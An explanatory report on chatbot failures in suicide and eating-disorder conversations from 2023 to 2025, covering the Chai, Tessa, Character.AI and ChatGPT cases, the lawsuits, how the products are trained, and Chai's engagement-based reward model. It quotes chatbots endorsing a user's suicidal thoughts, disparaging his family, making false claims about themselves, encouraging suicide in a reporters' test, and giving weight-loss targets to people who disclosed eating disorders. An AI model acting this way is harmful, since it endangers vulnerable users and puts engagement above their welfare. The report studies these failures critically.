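# Chatbot failures in suicide and self-harm conversations, 2023 to 2025

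## The cases, the evidence and how these chatbots work

Readers who are in distress, or worried about someone else, can call or message a local crisis line for help.

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation with its user, usually in writing. Between 2023 and 2025, four chatbots (Chai, Tessa, Character.AI and ChatGPT) drew public attention for what they wrote to people who were suicidal or at risk of an eating disorder. Several users died by suicide, families went to newspapers or to court, and one health charity withdrew its chatbot. Most of the argument since then has been about whether the chatbot sympathised with a feeling or went along with a plan, whether anybody brought in a human being once the danger was visible, and whether the way companies train these products and earn money from them favoured keeping the user talking.

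The cases come from a very large number of conversations. *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), reports that millions of people already use chatbots for mental health support, including up to one in eight adolescents in the United States. A handful of cases can show how a chatbot fails but not how often, and they leave out any conversation that helped.

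### The cases

The earliest death to become widely known was in Belgium. La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023) reported that a man in his thirties, whom it called Pierre, died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with "Eliza" on the companion app Chai. Eliza was a persona, a named character that a chatbot's makers set it up to play. According to Belga News Agency's *We will live as one in heaven*, the app's founder told La Libre that his team was working on safety, and users who mention suicidal thoughts now get a message pointing to prevention services.

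Tessa is the only chatbot among these cases that nobody has linked to a death. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered it as a prevention resource, and the company Cass ran it. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May 2023 after a tester showed that it was giving dieting tips.

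Character.AI lets people talk with fictional characters. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued its maker and Google over the death of her son Sewell Setzer III, who died on 28 February 2024 aged 14. Her allegations are in the *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (Garcia, 2024). Other families sued too. In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The settled suits covered the suicides of two teenagers, according to *Google, Character.AI To Settle Suicide, Violent Content Suits* (Kang, 2026). The Florida court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The company had already said that it would remove open-ended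 chats for under-18s from 24 November 2025. The Kentucky Attorney General describes this change as less than a full ban, since other features stayed open to them.

The lawsuits over ChatGPT are the largest group of cases and still growing. Matthew and Maria Raine filed the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) on 26 August 2025 over the death of their son Adam, who was 16. In November, more families sued over the deaths by suicide of Amaurie Lacey, 17, Zane Shamblin, 23, Joshua Enneking, 26, and Joe Ceccanti, 48, according to the Tech Justice Law Project's announcement of the suits. On 3 February 2026, a judge combined the California cases into one proceeding, the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, counted twelve cases at that point,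 not all of which concern a death. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reported another suit in October 2026, over a death that April.

| Date | Product | Type of system | Outcome | Main kind of record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Chai ("Eliza") | Companion persona on a language model | One man died by suicide; the company added a crisis message | Conversations that La Libre read; his widow's account |
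| 2023 | Tessa | Scripted prevention chatbot with a later generative feature | NEDA took it offline | Testers' screenshots; statements from NEDA and Cass |
| Deaths in 2023 and 2024 | Character.AI | Fictional personas on a language model | Two teenagers died by suicide; settlement agreed in January 2026 | Excerpts that the families' lawyers chose |
| Deaths in 2025 | ChatGPT | General-purpose assistant on a language model | Five people died by suicide in the suits filed by November 2025; OpenAI denies responsibility in the Raine case | Excerpts that the families' lawyers chose; full Raine logs filed under seal |

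Garcia and the Raines both sued under product liability law, alleging that the chatbots' designs were defective and that the companies failed to warn users. Much of each case therefore depends on how the products work.

### From a message to a reply

Chai, Character.AI and ChatGPT all run on language models, programs trained on text that write replies by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. The model uses the whole conversation so far to compute a probability for each possible next piece. For example, after "I had a terrible", the word "day" gets a high probability and "giraffe" a tiny one. The software picks a piece, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Nothing in this process checks whether a statement is true or advice is safe. Replies are careful when training or instructions have made careful words likely at that point.

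Developers usually put a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions to the chatbot, before the user's messages in the text that the model continues. On a companion app, these instructions describe the persona. Lovens (2023), in *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal*, interviewed Mieke De Ketelaere, an engineer who teaches AI ethics and who had read Pierre's exchanges with Eliza. She explained that creators on such a platform pick traits for their character, such as jealous, naive or loving, and can import stretches of human dialogue on top of a ready-made model. Choosing "jealous" makes jealous sentences more likely, regardless of who is reading them. As a first safeguard, developers can add an instruction to drop the role when a user mentions suicide. This instruction is easy to write, but it is only one part of the text the model continues, and the rest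 of the conversation pushes the model to stay in the role.

Developers train the raw model further to turn it into a finished product. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), this training uses people's preferences. People compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. The developer uses many such choices to build a reward model, a second model that scores candidate replies. In the standard method, if replies A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the estimated chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The developer then either adjusts the chatbot to produce higher-scoring replies, or leaves it unchanged, has it write several candidates and shows the user the one with the highest score.

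The formula has no term for the user's welfare. It captures what the raters liked, and Saltz and Leibowicz note that reward models trained on human feedback favour agreeable replies. This preference is one source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. Developers can add a safeguard at this stage by changing which replies score highly, for instance by having clinicians rate conversations about suicide. Done well, this affects every reply the model writes, which a banner or a filter can't do. It is also hard to inspect from outside, because the training shifts millions of probabilities and doesn't produce a rule that anyone can read.

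A moderation classifier is a separate model that scores messages or images for categories such as self-harm. It can check the user's message before the chatbot answers, or the draft reply before the user sees it. The developer sets the score threshold for flagging a message. A lower threshold catches more people in danger but also flags more novelists and students writing essays on *Hamlet*. Someone must also decide what happens when a message is flagged. Saltz and Leibowicz found different choices in early 2026: on Anthropic's Claude, a high score brought up a banner with crisis resources; Google's policy was to redirect the user to such resources without continuing the conversation; and Meta gave outside developers a classifier with a suicide and self-harm category and let them decide whether to block anything.

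Finally, a company can involve people as a safeguard, by having staff review flagged conversations or by alerting someone who knows the user. OpenAI sends safety notifications to parents who have linked their accounts to their teenagers' accounts. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), the company announced a similar option for adults, who would name a trusted contact in advance. As of early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that passed suicidal users directly to human support.

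Tessa started with a different design, which Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) describe in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*. It was a rule-based chatbot, which meant that people wrote all its replies in advance, and certain keywords triggered a crisis module. Such a chatbot can't invent a dangerous sentence, but it can easily use a harmless one in the wrong place, as when Tessa praised a user who had just said she hated her appearance. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* objects that Tessa was never truly rule-based, since it also used an AI algorithm to read the tone of a message. This objection seems to be more about the label than the risk, because the designers say the algorithm helped match the prewritten replies to the user's mood. A generative feature, which composes new sentences, came later.

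### What a trained layperson would do

It is fairer to judge these general-purpose chatbots by what an ordinary person learns in a short suicide-prevention course than by a psychiatrist's standard, because no company designed them as clinicians. The best-known course, Question, Persuade, Refer (QPR), trains "gatekeepers", members of the public who may be the first to hear that someone is in trouble. They learn to ask directly whether the person is thinking of suicide, to persuade them to accept help and to connect them to it.

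How hard to press depends on how serious a person's suicidal thoughts are. Clinicians can grade these thoughts, known as suicidal ideation, with the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale. Level 1 is passive ideation, a wish to be dead or not to wake up. Level 2 is active thoughts of ending one's life, without specifics. Level 3 adds thoughts of how to do it but no intention of acting, level 4 involves some intention, and level 5 involves intention with a specific plan. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) used test messages at three of these grades (passive, active and intent) to see whether chatbots respond to the difference.

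The scale gives people a shared vocabulary, but it is poor at predicting who will die by suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz cite Robert Litman, a founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. People also move up and down the scale, sometimes within one conversation, so asking once isn't enough.

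Most people who see a crisis line's number after searching online about suicide don't call it, and Nepal and colleagues point out that those with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help. A responder should therefore expect the person to refuse at first. In QPR, the responder then asks what stands in the way. It might be cost, a waiting list, shame, or fear that a call will lead to a police visit or a hospital stay against their will. Each obstacle needs a different response, and repeating the phone number doesn't address any of them.

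Nepal and colleagues drew four criteria for a good response from this training and from clinical guidelines: the chatbot should name specific sources of help, acknowledge its limits compared with a person, ask about barriers to getting help, and persist more when the disclosure is more severe. Asking about barriers seems to be the rarest in practice, since in their audit of 17 chatbots only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked what was preventing it. The criteria are a reasonable standard for judging a transcript, but they don't prove that a different reply would have saved someone. Programmes that promote help-seeking have improved people's attitudes to getting help but haven't, on average, changed whether they get it, and nobody has yet tested how persistent a chatbot should be.

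The distinction between validation and endorsement comes up in every case. Validation is telling someone that their feeling is understandable, which counsellors also do. Endorsement is treating a harmful belief, plan or act as reasonable. If a learner driver fails her test and writes that she is hopeless and will never try again, "That's a miserable result after all those lessons" validates her disappointment, while "You're right, some people just can't drive, so you may as well give up" endorses her conclusion. Both replies sound warm, and a rater in a hurry might well score them the same. Saltz and Leibowicz describe skilled clinicians as validating the feeling and then gently questioning the belief.

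A referral is a reply that urges the user to contact a crisis line, a clinician or a trusted person. Escalation brings in a human. Suppose a student tells a college's homework chatbot that he has been too homesick to go to class. The chatbot makes a referral if it tells him the student adviser has open hours on Tuesdays and suggests dropping by, but he still has to go himself. It escalates if the college has set it up to offer a call and the adviser phones him that afternoon. Clinicians call this kind of direct connection a warm handoff. Research that Saltz and Leibowicz cite found warm handoffs more effective than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety, which is some reason to think that showing users a phone number is less effective than escalation.

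### How much each record can support

There is no complete public record of the conversations for any of the deaths. The records are incomplete in different ways, and those differences should matter more than how disturbing a particular line is.

In the Chai case, La Libre's journalists read the conversations, which Pierre's family had found saved on his computer and phone. Their report is good evidence for the wording of the passages they printed. It is fair evidence that the chatbot almost always went along with his reasoning, though readers have to trust the newspaper's selection. The saved conversations also show only what appeared on the screen, not which model wrote the replies or whether a person typed any of them. La Libre's report said that Eliza used ChatGPT technology, but Lovens's interview the same day identified the model as GPT-J, an open-source alternative to an older OpenAI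 model. De Ketelaere at first suspected that developers were typing some replies themselves, and dropped the idea only when she learned from their online discussions that the rules forbade it. The widow's testimony covers things the conversations could not, such as her husband's state of mind in the two years before. Her conviction that he would still be alive without Eliza, however, is a judgement about cause.

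Testers' screenshots are good evidence that a system could produce a given reply to a given message. They can't show how often it did, or whether any patient saw the same reply and came to harm. Sharon Maxwell's screenshots of Tessa are stronger evidence than most because of how NEDA and Cass responded. By her account, which Fortune (2023) reported, NEDA officials first called her claims a lie, then deleted the post after she sent the images. Cass's founder then confirmed that an upgrade had added a generative feature. It is harder to tell from a screenshot where a particular sentence came from, and Cass and Tessa's designers still disagreed about who had written an earlier reply that a tester captured in October 2022.

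Most of what the public knows about Character.AI and ChatGPT comes from excerpts in complaints. A complaint sets out the plaintiff's allegations, and an answer is the defendant's formal reply. Neither is a finding of fact. The excerpts are probably accurate, since the defendant has the originals and would quickly expose a fabrication, but they can mislead by leaving out context. PolitiFact's *Chatbots’ ‘friend’-like qualities draw scrutiny* notes that one much-quoted passage to Adam Raine comes from a 384-word reply, of which the article reprints about 40 words. The missing text could make a chatbot's response look better or worse. A screenshot from the Garcia suit, reprinted in ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, shows the chatbot asking Sewell whether he had been considering suicide, as QPR would have a person do. Readers would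 need to see the lines that follow to judge whether the question led to anything useful.

Complaints also mix quotations with claims that have much weaker support. Garcia makes several of her claims about Google's role "on information and belief", a legal phrase for claims the plaintiff believes but can't yet prove. The Volokh Conspiracy similarly cautions that the motion to join the ChatGPT cases is a partisan presentation. Garcia's case ended in a settlement, so no jury weighed her excerpts against the rest of the log.

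The best record for judging a chatbot's conduct over months would be the full chat log, with timestamps and the user's replies. Such a log exists in the Raine case. OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint had used "selective portions" of the chats and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. In an update on 17 December 2025, OpenAI added that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed and that the court would decide what becomes public.

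The existence of a log like that supports very little until outsiders can read it and check each side's claims about it. OpenAI said in its answer that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). That number and the family's excerpts can both be accurate, because the count leaves out what the rest of each reply said, whether the chatbot asked why he wasn't taking the advice, and what it wrote after he turned the advice down.

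## How the Tessa eating-disorder bot came to give dieting advice

Tessa has a fuller research record than the chatbots in the lawsuits. Its designers ran a randomised trial, read tens of thousands of users' messages and published both studies before NEDA put the chatbot on its website in February 2022. But by the time Tessa was giving dieting tips in May 2023, the company operating it had added a feature that neither study covered.

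### A scripted course and its trial

Tessa grew out of Student Bodies, an online prevention course based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and change related habits. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the work, told the medical news site MDedge that the course worked better when a human moderator gave participants feedback and encouragement. Moderators cost money, so her team hoped a chatbot could provide some of that encouragement. NEDA gave the team funding in 2018, according to KFF Health News' *What Does a Chatbot Know About Eating Disorders?*, and the company X2AI, later renamed Cass, supplied the software. The resulting programme, Body Positive, had an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as the thin ideal, the media and critical comments.

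In *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention*, Fitzsimmons-Craft, Chan and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder either to use the chatbot (352 women) or to join a waiting list (348). Over six months, worries about weight and shape fell further in the chatbot group, by about 0.2 standard deviations. This small effect would put the average chatbot user ahead of roughly 58% of the waiting list. Overall eating-disorder symptoms improved more in the chatbot group at three months (by 0.29 standard deviations) but not detectably more at six. The researchers found no difference in depression, anxiety or how far the women had absorbed the thin ideal. The odds of staying free of a clinical eating disorder at six months were about twice as high in the chatbot group (odds ratio 2.13, 95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59).

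Those are decent results for something so cheap to run. But people on the waiting list got nothing, so the trial can't separate the effect of Tessa's content from the effect of getting any attention at all. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* recommends comparing such a chatbot with one that talks about something else.

Tessa was designed for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder but did not yet have one. Chan and colleagues turned away women who screened positive for an eating disorder when recruiting for their study of Tessa's conversations, and gave them referral information that included NEDA's helpline.

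### Praise written in advance

Chan and colleagues reviewed 52,129 comments from 2,409 users. The most common problem was that users gave answers the scriptwriters hadn't expected. Each question had a stored reply, and the writers had made many of these replies cheerful to encourage users to continue the course. When Tessa asked for a small healthy-eating goal, one user's goal was not to eat, and Tessa replied with a suggestion to "pat yourself on the back" for the hard work. Another user, asked when she had felt best about her body, said it was when she was underweight, and Tessa called it "awesome" that she could recognise such a moment.

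Both replies count as endorsement because they praise a harmful plan or belief as an achievement. No language model wrote them, and no one trained the software to keep people talking. If nobody checks a chatbot's replies against what users actually type, it can therefore fail this way even when an expert has approved every word.

The team's repairs only partly worked. They replaced much of the praise with neutral wording and used the tone-reading algorithm to choose among several replies. The bot would now thank the user who planned not to eat for thinking about the question, but it still wouldn't mention the plan. The crisis module also raised false alarms. When one user wrote that she was only hurting herself by joining in negative talk about bodies, the keywords triggered a question about suicide, and the conversation looped until she gave up. The team kept the module on because it might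 catch a real crisis.

Some repairs also broke working features. After the team added a system-wide reminder message in January 2020, some users could no longer unsubscribe. The reviewers eventually got the chatbot working well, and found only minor errors in the 26,305 lines of user comments they read from March 2020 onwards. They still advised reviewing transcripts regularly, even for a "finalized" chatbot, because any later change could introduce new faults.

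### The upgrade and the closed helpline

Cass made such a change within a year of the launch. According to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023), the company added an AI component to its chatbots, including Tessa, later in 2022. Its founder, Michiel Rauws, told Michigan Public that this was an "enhanced question and answer feature" and part of a systems upgrade. The new version could make up a reply when a question fell outside the script, whereas the old one would have said it had no answer and directed the user back to the course.

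There were two warnings before the public failure. In October 2022, Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating-disorder charity, took screenshots of Tessa sorting snacks into healthy and unhealthy ones, and NEDA passed them on. The wording was quickly removed. Rauws says it was scripted, but Fitzsimmons-Craft says her team never wrote it. The known dates don't show whether it was scripted, because the upgrade came at an unspecified point in 2022. Rauws also says that early in 2023 NEDA reported a second answer outside its guidelines, this time from the generative feature. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said she didn't know which incident he meant.

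Meanwhile, NEDA was closing the helpline it had run for more than 20 years. The helpline had a handful of paid staff and up to about 200 volunteers, and nearly 70,000 people used it in 2022. Demand had more than doubled since before the pandemic. KFF Health News reported that the helpline couldn't respond immediately to 46% of first contacts and that some people waited six to eleven days. Managers also worried about legal liability, because more callers were in crisis and the volunteers had no crisis training. The staff told NEDA on 27 March 2023 that their vote to unionise had been certified, and four days later they learned they would lose their jobs. NEDA denies that the two events were connected.

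NEDA's leaders also deny that Tessa replaced the helpline. Thompson told VentureBeat that a chatbot "cannot replace human interaction" and that NEDA had been considering the closure for three years. But in a recording of the 31 March call, which KFF Health News and NPR obtained, the board's chair told staff to expect "a transition to Tessa" around 1 June. Whatever NEDA intended, the closure was likely to change who used the chatbot. Tessa's designers had sent people who already had an eating disorder to the helpline, but those people would now find Tessa on the website and no helpline.

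### Ordinary advice for the wrong reader

Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried Tessa in late May 2023. She asked how it supported people with eating disorders, then asked for healthy eating tips. According to Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?*, she also asked whether she could lose weight safely without "engaging" her eating disorder. Tessa said yes and gave her standard dieting advice, including numerical targets.

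Tessa's advice to the psychologist Alexis Conason was even harder to excuse. According to her account in The Daily Dot's *‘This robot causes harm’* (2023), she began by telling Tessa that she had gained weight, hated her body and had a therapist who advised against weight loss because of her eating disorder. Tessa replied with general tips on healthy, sustainable weight loss. When she asked for a daily target, it gave her one and recommended consulting a dietitian or healthcare provider.

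Most of this advice could have appeared in an ordinary health leaflet. But people with eating disorders often pursue weight loss as part of their illness, and Conason objected that the chatbot had confirmed that goal as important. For *From Symptoms to Systems*, Winecoff and Klyman (2025) interviewed 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates, who said that people with anorexia may turn general guidance into rigid rules. One gave the example of a doughnut, which is a poor breakfast for someone with diabetes but may be the healthiest choice for someone with anorexia. When such a patient asks about food, a clinician will often respond to the worry behind the question instead of answering it literally.

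A filter for offensive or self-harm text would probably have allowed Tessa's replies, which contained no abuse or mention of self-harm and would be harmless to many other readers. Safety benchmarks can also miss such advice. Winecoff and Klyman point out that the first AI safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, had an eating-disorder category but limited it to content encouraging intentional self-harm and explicitly excluded dieting advice. A filter built to that definition could score perfectly and still allow everything Maxwell received. Blocking every mention of food or weight would be a poor remedy because it would also block people seeking help with recovery.

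The filter, or the chatbot itself, has to judge the reply together with what the user has disclosed, and current models still do this unreliably. In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) put 97 questions from an online eating-disorder community to three open-weight models, which anyone can download. Given only the question, the models did worst on general diet advice and on encouraging disordered behaviour. Telling the models explicitly that the user had an eating disorder raised their safety scores by 10 to 14 points out of 100. Scores were lower for users whose profile gave a high body mass index, by about 15 points in two models and 25 in the third, although people of any size can have an eating disorder. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) found that no model responded safely every time, and that some gave unsafe advice in response to most of the risky requests.

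### Who knew about the change

NEDA's first explanations assumed that Tessa was still running on its script. Thompson told The Daily Dot that Tessa was an "algorithmic program" and not a highly functional AI system. In a statement to Cheddar News, the charity said its arrangement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming" and that somebody had hacked the chatbot over the weekend. Some news reports also described Tessa as scripted, including *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023), which said it had a limited number of programmed responses.

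That description fits the version in the trial but not the one that failed. Rauws had little reason to invent the generative feature, since blaming the script would have suited him better. Fitzsimmons-Craft read Maxwell's conversation and told the television station KSHB that something had allowed "ChatGPT-like functionality" into a program never designed for it. The old script was still there. In an account preserved by the AI Incident Database, an archive of reports on AI failures, Maxwell said that when she asked whether the tips would help her lose weight, Tessa went back to its text about Body Positive. The version that failed therefore combined scripted and generated text, which may help explain why people who had seen only the scripted part were so sure that Tessa just followed a script.

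Hacking is a weak explanation for the dieting advice. Rauws told HuffPost's *The National Eating Disorders Association Disabled Its Chatbot* (2023) that traffic had risen by 600% and that some visitors were "trying to trick Tessa". But news of the helpline's closure had sent many curious people to the site, and Maxwell and Conason asked the kinds of questions a patient would ask. Tricking the bot also couldn't have made its original script produce new sentences.

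Cass and NEDA still disagree about whether Cass had permission to upgrade Tessa. Rauws says the contract allowed it. Thompson says NEDA "was never advised of these changes" and would not have approved them. Both may be right, because a contract can allow a supplier to upgrade its software without requiring it to announce each upgrade. If so, the agreement was unsuitable for a health programme, because changing who or what writes the replies changes the treatment. If Rauws's account of the early 2023 incident is accurate, NEDA also had a reason to ask questions months before Maxwell did.

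Rauws defended Cass by telling The Wall Street Journal that the feature drew only on authoritative sources, that its answers carried disclaimers and that the company fixed reported flaws in under an hour. None of these measures addresses the problem of an eating-disorder bot giving weight-loss advice. Authoritative sources can also contain such advice, and Conason received a disclaimer along with the target.

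### What a retest would have needed

*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* points out that nobody can assume a trial's results still hold after a software upgrade. NEDA said Tessa would stay offline until the charity and the original researchers had revalidated all its content, and would return only with the rule-based approach. Revalidating a script is tedious but possible, since a clinician can read every line. Other teams have stayed with scripts for the same kind of work. One example is JEM, a rule-based body-image chatbot that Sharp, Marini and colleagues (2026) evaluated in *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada*.

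When a chatbot writes its own answers, testers can't read every answer in advance, so they have to sample. Tessa's testers would have needed to start with the plain questions about food and weight that its visitors were bound to ask, including visitors who already had an eating disorder. Some test users should disclose the illness and others only hint at it, and their body size, sex and race should vary. The tests also have to run over several turns, because the worst answers Maxwell received came after follow-up questions.

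Testers would have to ask each question many times, because a generated answer can differ from one attempt to the next. Thompson put Tessa's off-message replies at 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages, and she told HuffPost that even this rate was unacceptable. If each reply had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, the probability of seeing no harmful reply in 3,000 independent attempts would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. A team would therefore need around 3,000 harmless answers to relevant questions to be reasonably confident that the true rate was below 0.1%.

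Somebody with clinical knowledge must then grade the answers by their likely effect on a vulnerable reader. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for a disclaimer if the harmful advice was still there, so Tessa's answers to Conason would have failed. They used an AI model to grade the answers and checked a sample of its ratings against a clinician's. The model rated the risk lower than the clinician did in 18% of cases and higher in 7%, so automated grading alone would probably make a chatbot look safer than it is.

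Chan and colleagues wanted people to keep reading the transcripts because even a good test before release would miss things. Their reviewers read 4,000 to 5,000 lines in two hours or less. At that pace, one person would have needed about 12 hours to read the 25,000 messages that Thompson counted.

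## The Belgian Chai case and training a companion to keep users talking

Unlike Tessa, which taught a course, Chai sold conversation as entertainment. It offered personas such as "your goth friend" and "possessive girlfriend", and let users write their own. According to Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023), the app's default persona was named Eliza, and a search for that name brought up several other user-made personas. The press reports don't identify which Eliza Pierre talked to.

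### Six weeks with Eliza

Pierre was a health researcher with a wife and two young children. His widow, whom La Libre called Claire, said his troubles began about two years before he died. He set aside his doctoral thesis after a disappointing publication and began reading about climate change, which became an obsession. He withdrew from his family, turned to religion and came to believe that only technology could prevent a disaster. During a bad period long before he found the chatbot, Claire urged him to go to a hospital emergency department. The psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to admit him or prescribe anything. He also saw another psychiatrist occasionally.

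His conversations with Eliza started with overpopulation and the limits of economic growth. Claire said he was soon typing morning and evening and that the chatbot had become like a drug to him.

La Libre quoted several of Eliza's remarks from the saved logs. When Pierre worried about what would become of his wife and children, Eliza wrote "They are dead." When he asked about his love for Claire, it wrote "I feel that you love me more than her." Later it promised to stay with him "forever" and added, "We will live together, as one person, in paradise." In what the newspaper described as their last exchange, Eliza asked why he hadn't acted sooner if he wanted to die, whether he had been suicidal before, and whether he still wanted to "join" it. He said he did and asked for a hug, and Eliza agreed.

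The best-known part of the story, Pierre's offer to sacrifice himself, comes from Claire. She told La Libre that when the family reread the conversations, they saw him raise the idea of giving his life if Eliza would look after the planet and save humanity through artificial intelligence. Her account of the offer is probably right, since she had the logs, but the newspaper printed neither the offer nor Eliza's answer, so readers can't check how the chatbot responded.

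Other outlets soon changed these details. Inquirer's *Belgian man’s conversations with chatbot lead to suicide* said the chatbot suggested the sacrifice. The Markup's *In AI We Don't Trust* (2023) presented the line about paradise as a reply to suicidal thoughts, whereas La Libre placed it after the exchange about Claire.

Some reports also named the wrong product. The Brussels Times headlined its 2023 report *Belgian man dies by suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT*, but on 29 March it withdrew its statement that OpenAI had developed the technology. Chai had built on GPT-J, a model released by the research group EleutherAI. Chai co-founder Thomas Rialan told Vice that it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work.

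### Reading the printed lines

The strongest sign of endorsement is in the last exchange. Eliza asked Pierre whether he had been suicidal before, a reasonable question that a trained gatekeeper might also have asked. He answered that he had been once, after taking a Bible verse as a sign from Eliza. A gatekeeper would have stopped there and tried to get him help. Eliza instead went far beyond validating his fear by asking whether he still wanted to join it, which treated his death as a way for the two of them to be together.

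If Claire's account of the bargain is accurate, Pierre also believed that a persona on a phone app could save the planet in return for his life. No diagnosis is public, so "delusional" can describe only his belief. A safe reply would have told him plainly that Eliza was a program and could not save the planet. In the interview with Lovens, De Ketelaere said that Eliza instead claimed to remember earlier discussions and told Pierre that he must separate his mind from his body. De Ketelaere said the chatbot could not remember earlier discussions.

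Eliza's possessive messages were a different problem. The chatbot told Pierre that his family was dead and compared his love for his wife with his love for the chatbot. A jealous character in a novel might talk like that, but these messages disparaged an isolated man's relationships with the people most likely to help him.

The printed exchanges contain no referral. De Ketelaere said the chat carried on "as if nothing had happened" after the word suicide came up, and Belga News Agency also reported that the chatbot did not try to dissuade Pierre. Reporters at a second newspaper, De Standaard, got a similar result without using his logs. For *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide* (2023), they created a chatbot persona called Shirley and posed as a depressed user. Shirley tried to cheer them up a few times, then encouraged suicide. The app showed no warning and suggested no support service.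 It did filter sexual content, but users could turn that filter off.

All of this rests on a small part of the chat record. La Libre printed about eleven of Eliza's remarks from six weeks of chat, roughly the number of replies Chai Research has reported for an average single conversation on its platform. The Flemish broadcaster VRT knew of the case weeks before La Libre's report and turned down an interview with Claire. Its journalist explained why in Verheyden (2023), *Is it true that only a chatbot encouraged a man to commit …*. VRT had asked the family's intermediary whether Pierre had earlier psychological problems, a possible psychosis or medication that might affect his behaviour, and the intermediary dismissed the questions as intrusive. La Libre's account of the emergency visit partly answers the first question. Verheyden thought the excerpt showed, at most, that the chatbot hadn't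 stopped Pierre. That seems to understate Eliza's role, given that it asked Pierre about joining it, but he was right that a few lines can't establish why someone died.

### How Chai rewarded the next message

Chai published its method of training for engagement in the same month as La Libre's report. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a cheaper version of RLHF that took its labels from what users did in the app instead of from paid raters.

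The researchers first trained GPT-J further on novels and other literature, because ordinary dialogue data had made its replies bland. They then collected signs that a reply had failed, such as the user leaving the conversation, asking for a new reply or editing the reply by hand. Chai was serving over 70 million replies a day, and the company's blog reported daily totals of 14 million retries, 2.1 million edits and 6 million ended conversations. Some users also gave star ratings, but a reward model trained on the ratings lengthened conversations much less.

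To turn an ended conversation into training data, the team chose a number K and marked the last K replies as unengaging (0) and all the earlier ones as engaging (1). In a conversation with eleven replies and K = 2, the first nine get a 1 and the last two get a 0. The reward model then learned to estimate

R(reply) = P(label is 1, given the reply and the conversation so far).

This reward model was a version of GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with GPT-J's 6 billion. Its later version read only the last 256 tokens, or pieces of words, which is less than a page of text. If a user had mentioned suicide an hour earlier, the reward model usually wouldn't have received that message. Doubling the window to 512 tokens didn't lengthen conversations, so Chai had no reason, based on its engagement tests, to include more of the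 conversation.

Irvine and colleagues then used the reward model to choose among four candidate replies to each message, a method they call best-of-N sampling. The chatbot itself stayed the same, so switching off the reward model would have undone its effect.

The team tested the system on live users. They randomly assigned some people to the plain chatbot and others to the chatbot with a reward model, and compared the length of their conversations over about twelve hours. The best versions then went into a thirty-day test with at least 10,000 new users in each group. One of these longer tests compared three targets for the reward model:

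| The reward model predicted that the user would | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

All the figures are relative to the chatbot without a reward model. If 100 of every 1,000 new users would have been active on day 30 anyway, a 30.3% gain makes it about 130. Those are large effects for a small model that only picks among drafts. The paper's abstract reports that conversations grew by up to 70% and says this "translates to" the gain in retention, but the version that kept the most users made conversations only 16.8% longer. The version that predicted only whether users would keep talking produced the longest conversations and the smallest gain in retention. Increasing conversation length and improving retention are therefore partly separate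 goals, and Chai called retention its "north star metric".

Irvine and colleagues measured conversation length, retries, star ratings and retention, none of which shows whether a user came to harm or got help. They assumed that people talk longer when they find the replies captivating. That is reasonable for most users of an entertainment app, but people also keep talking because they are frightened or lonely, or because the chatbot discourages them from leaving.

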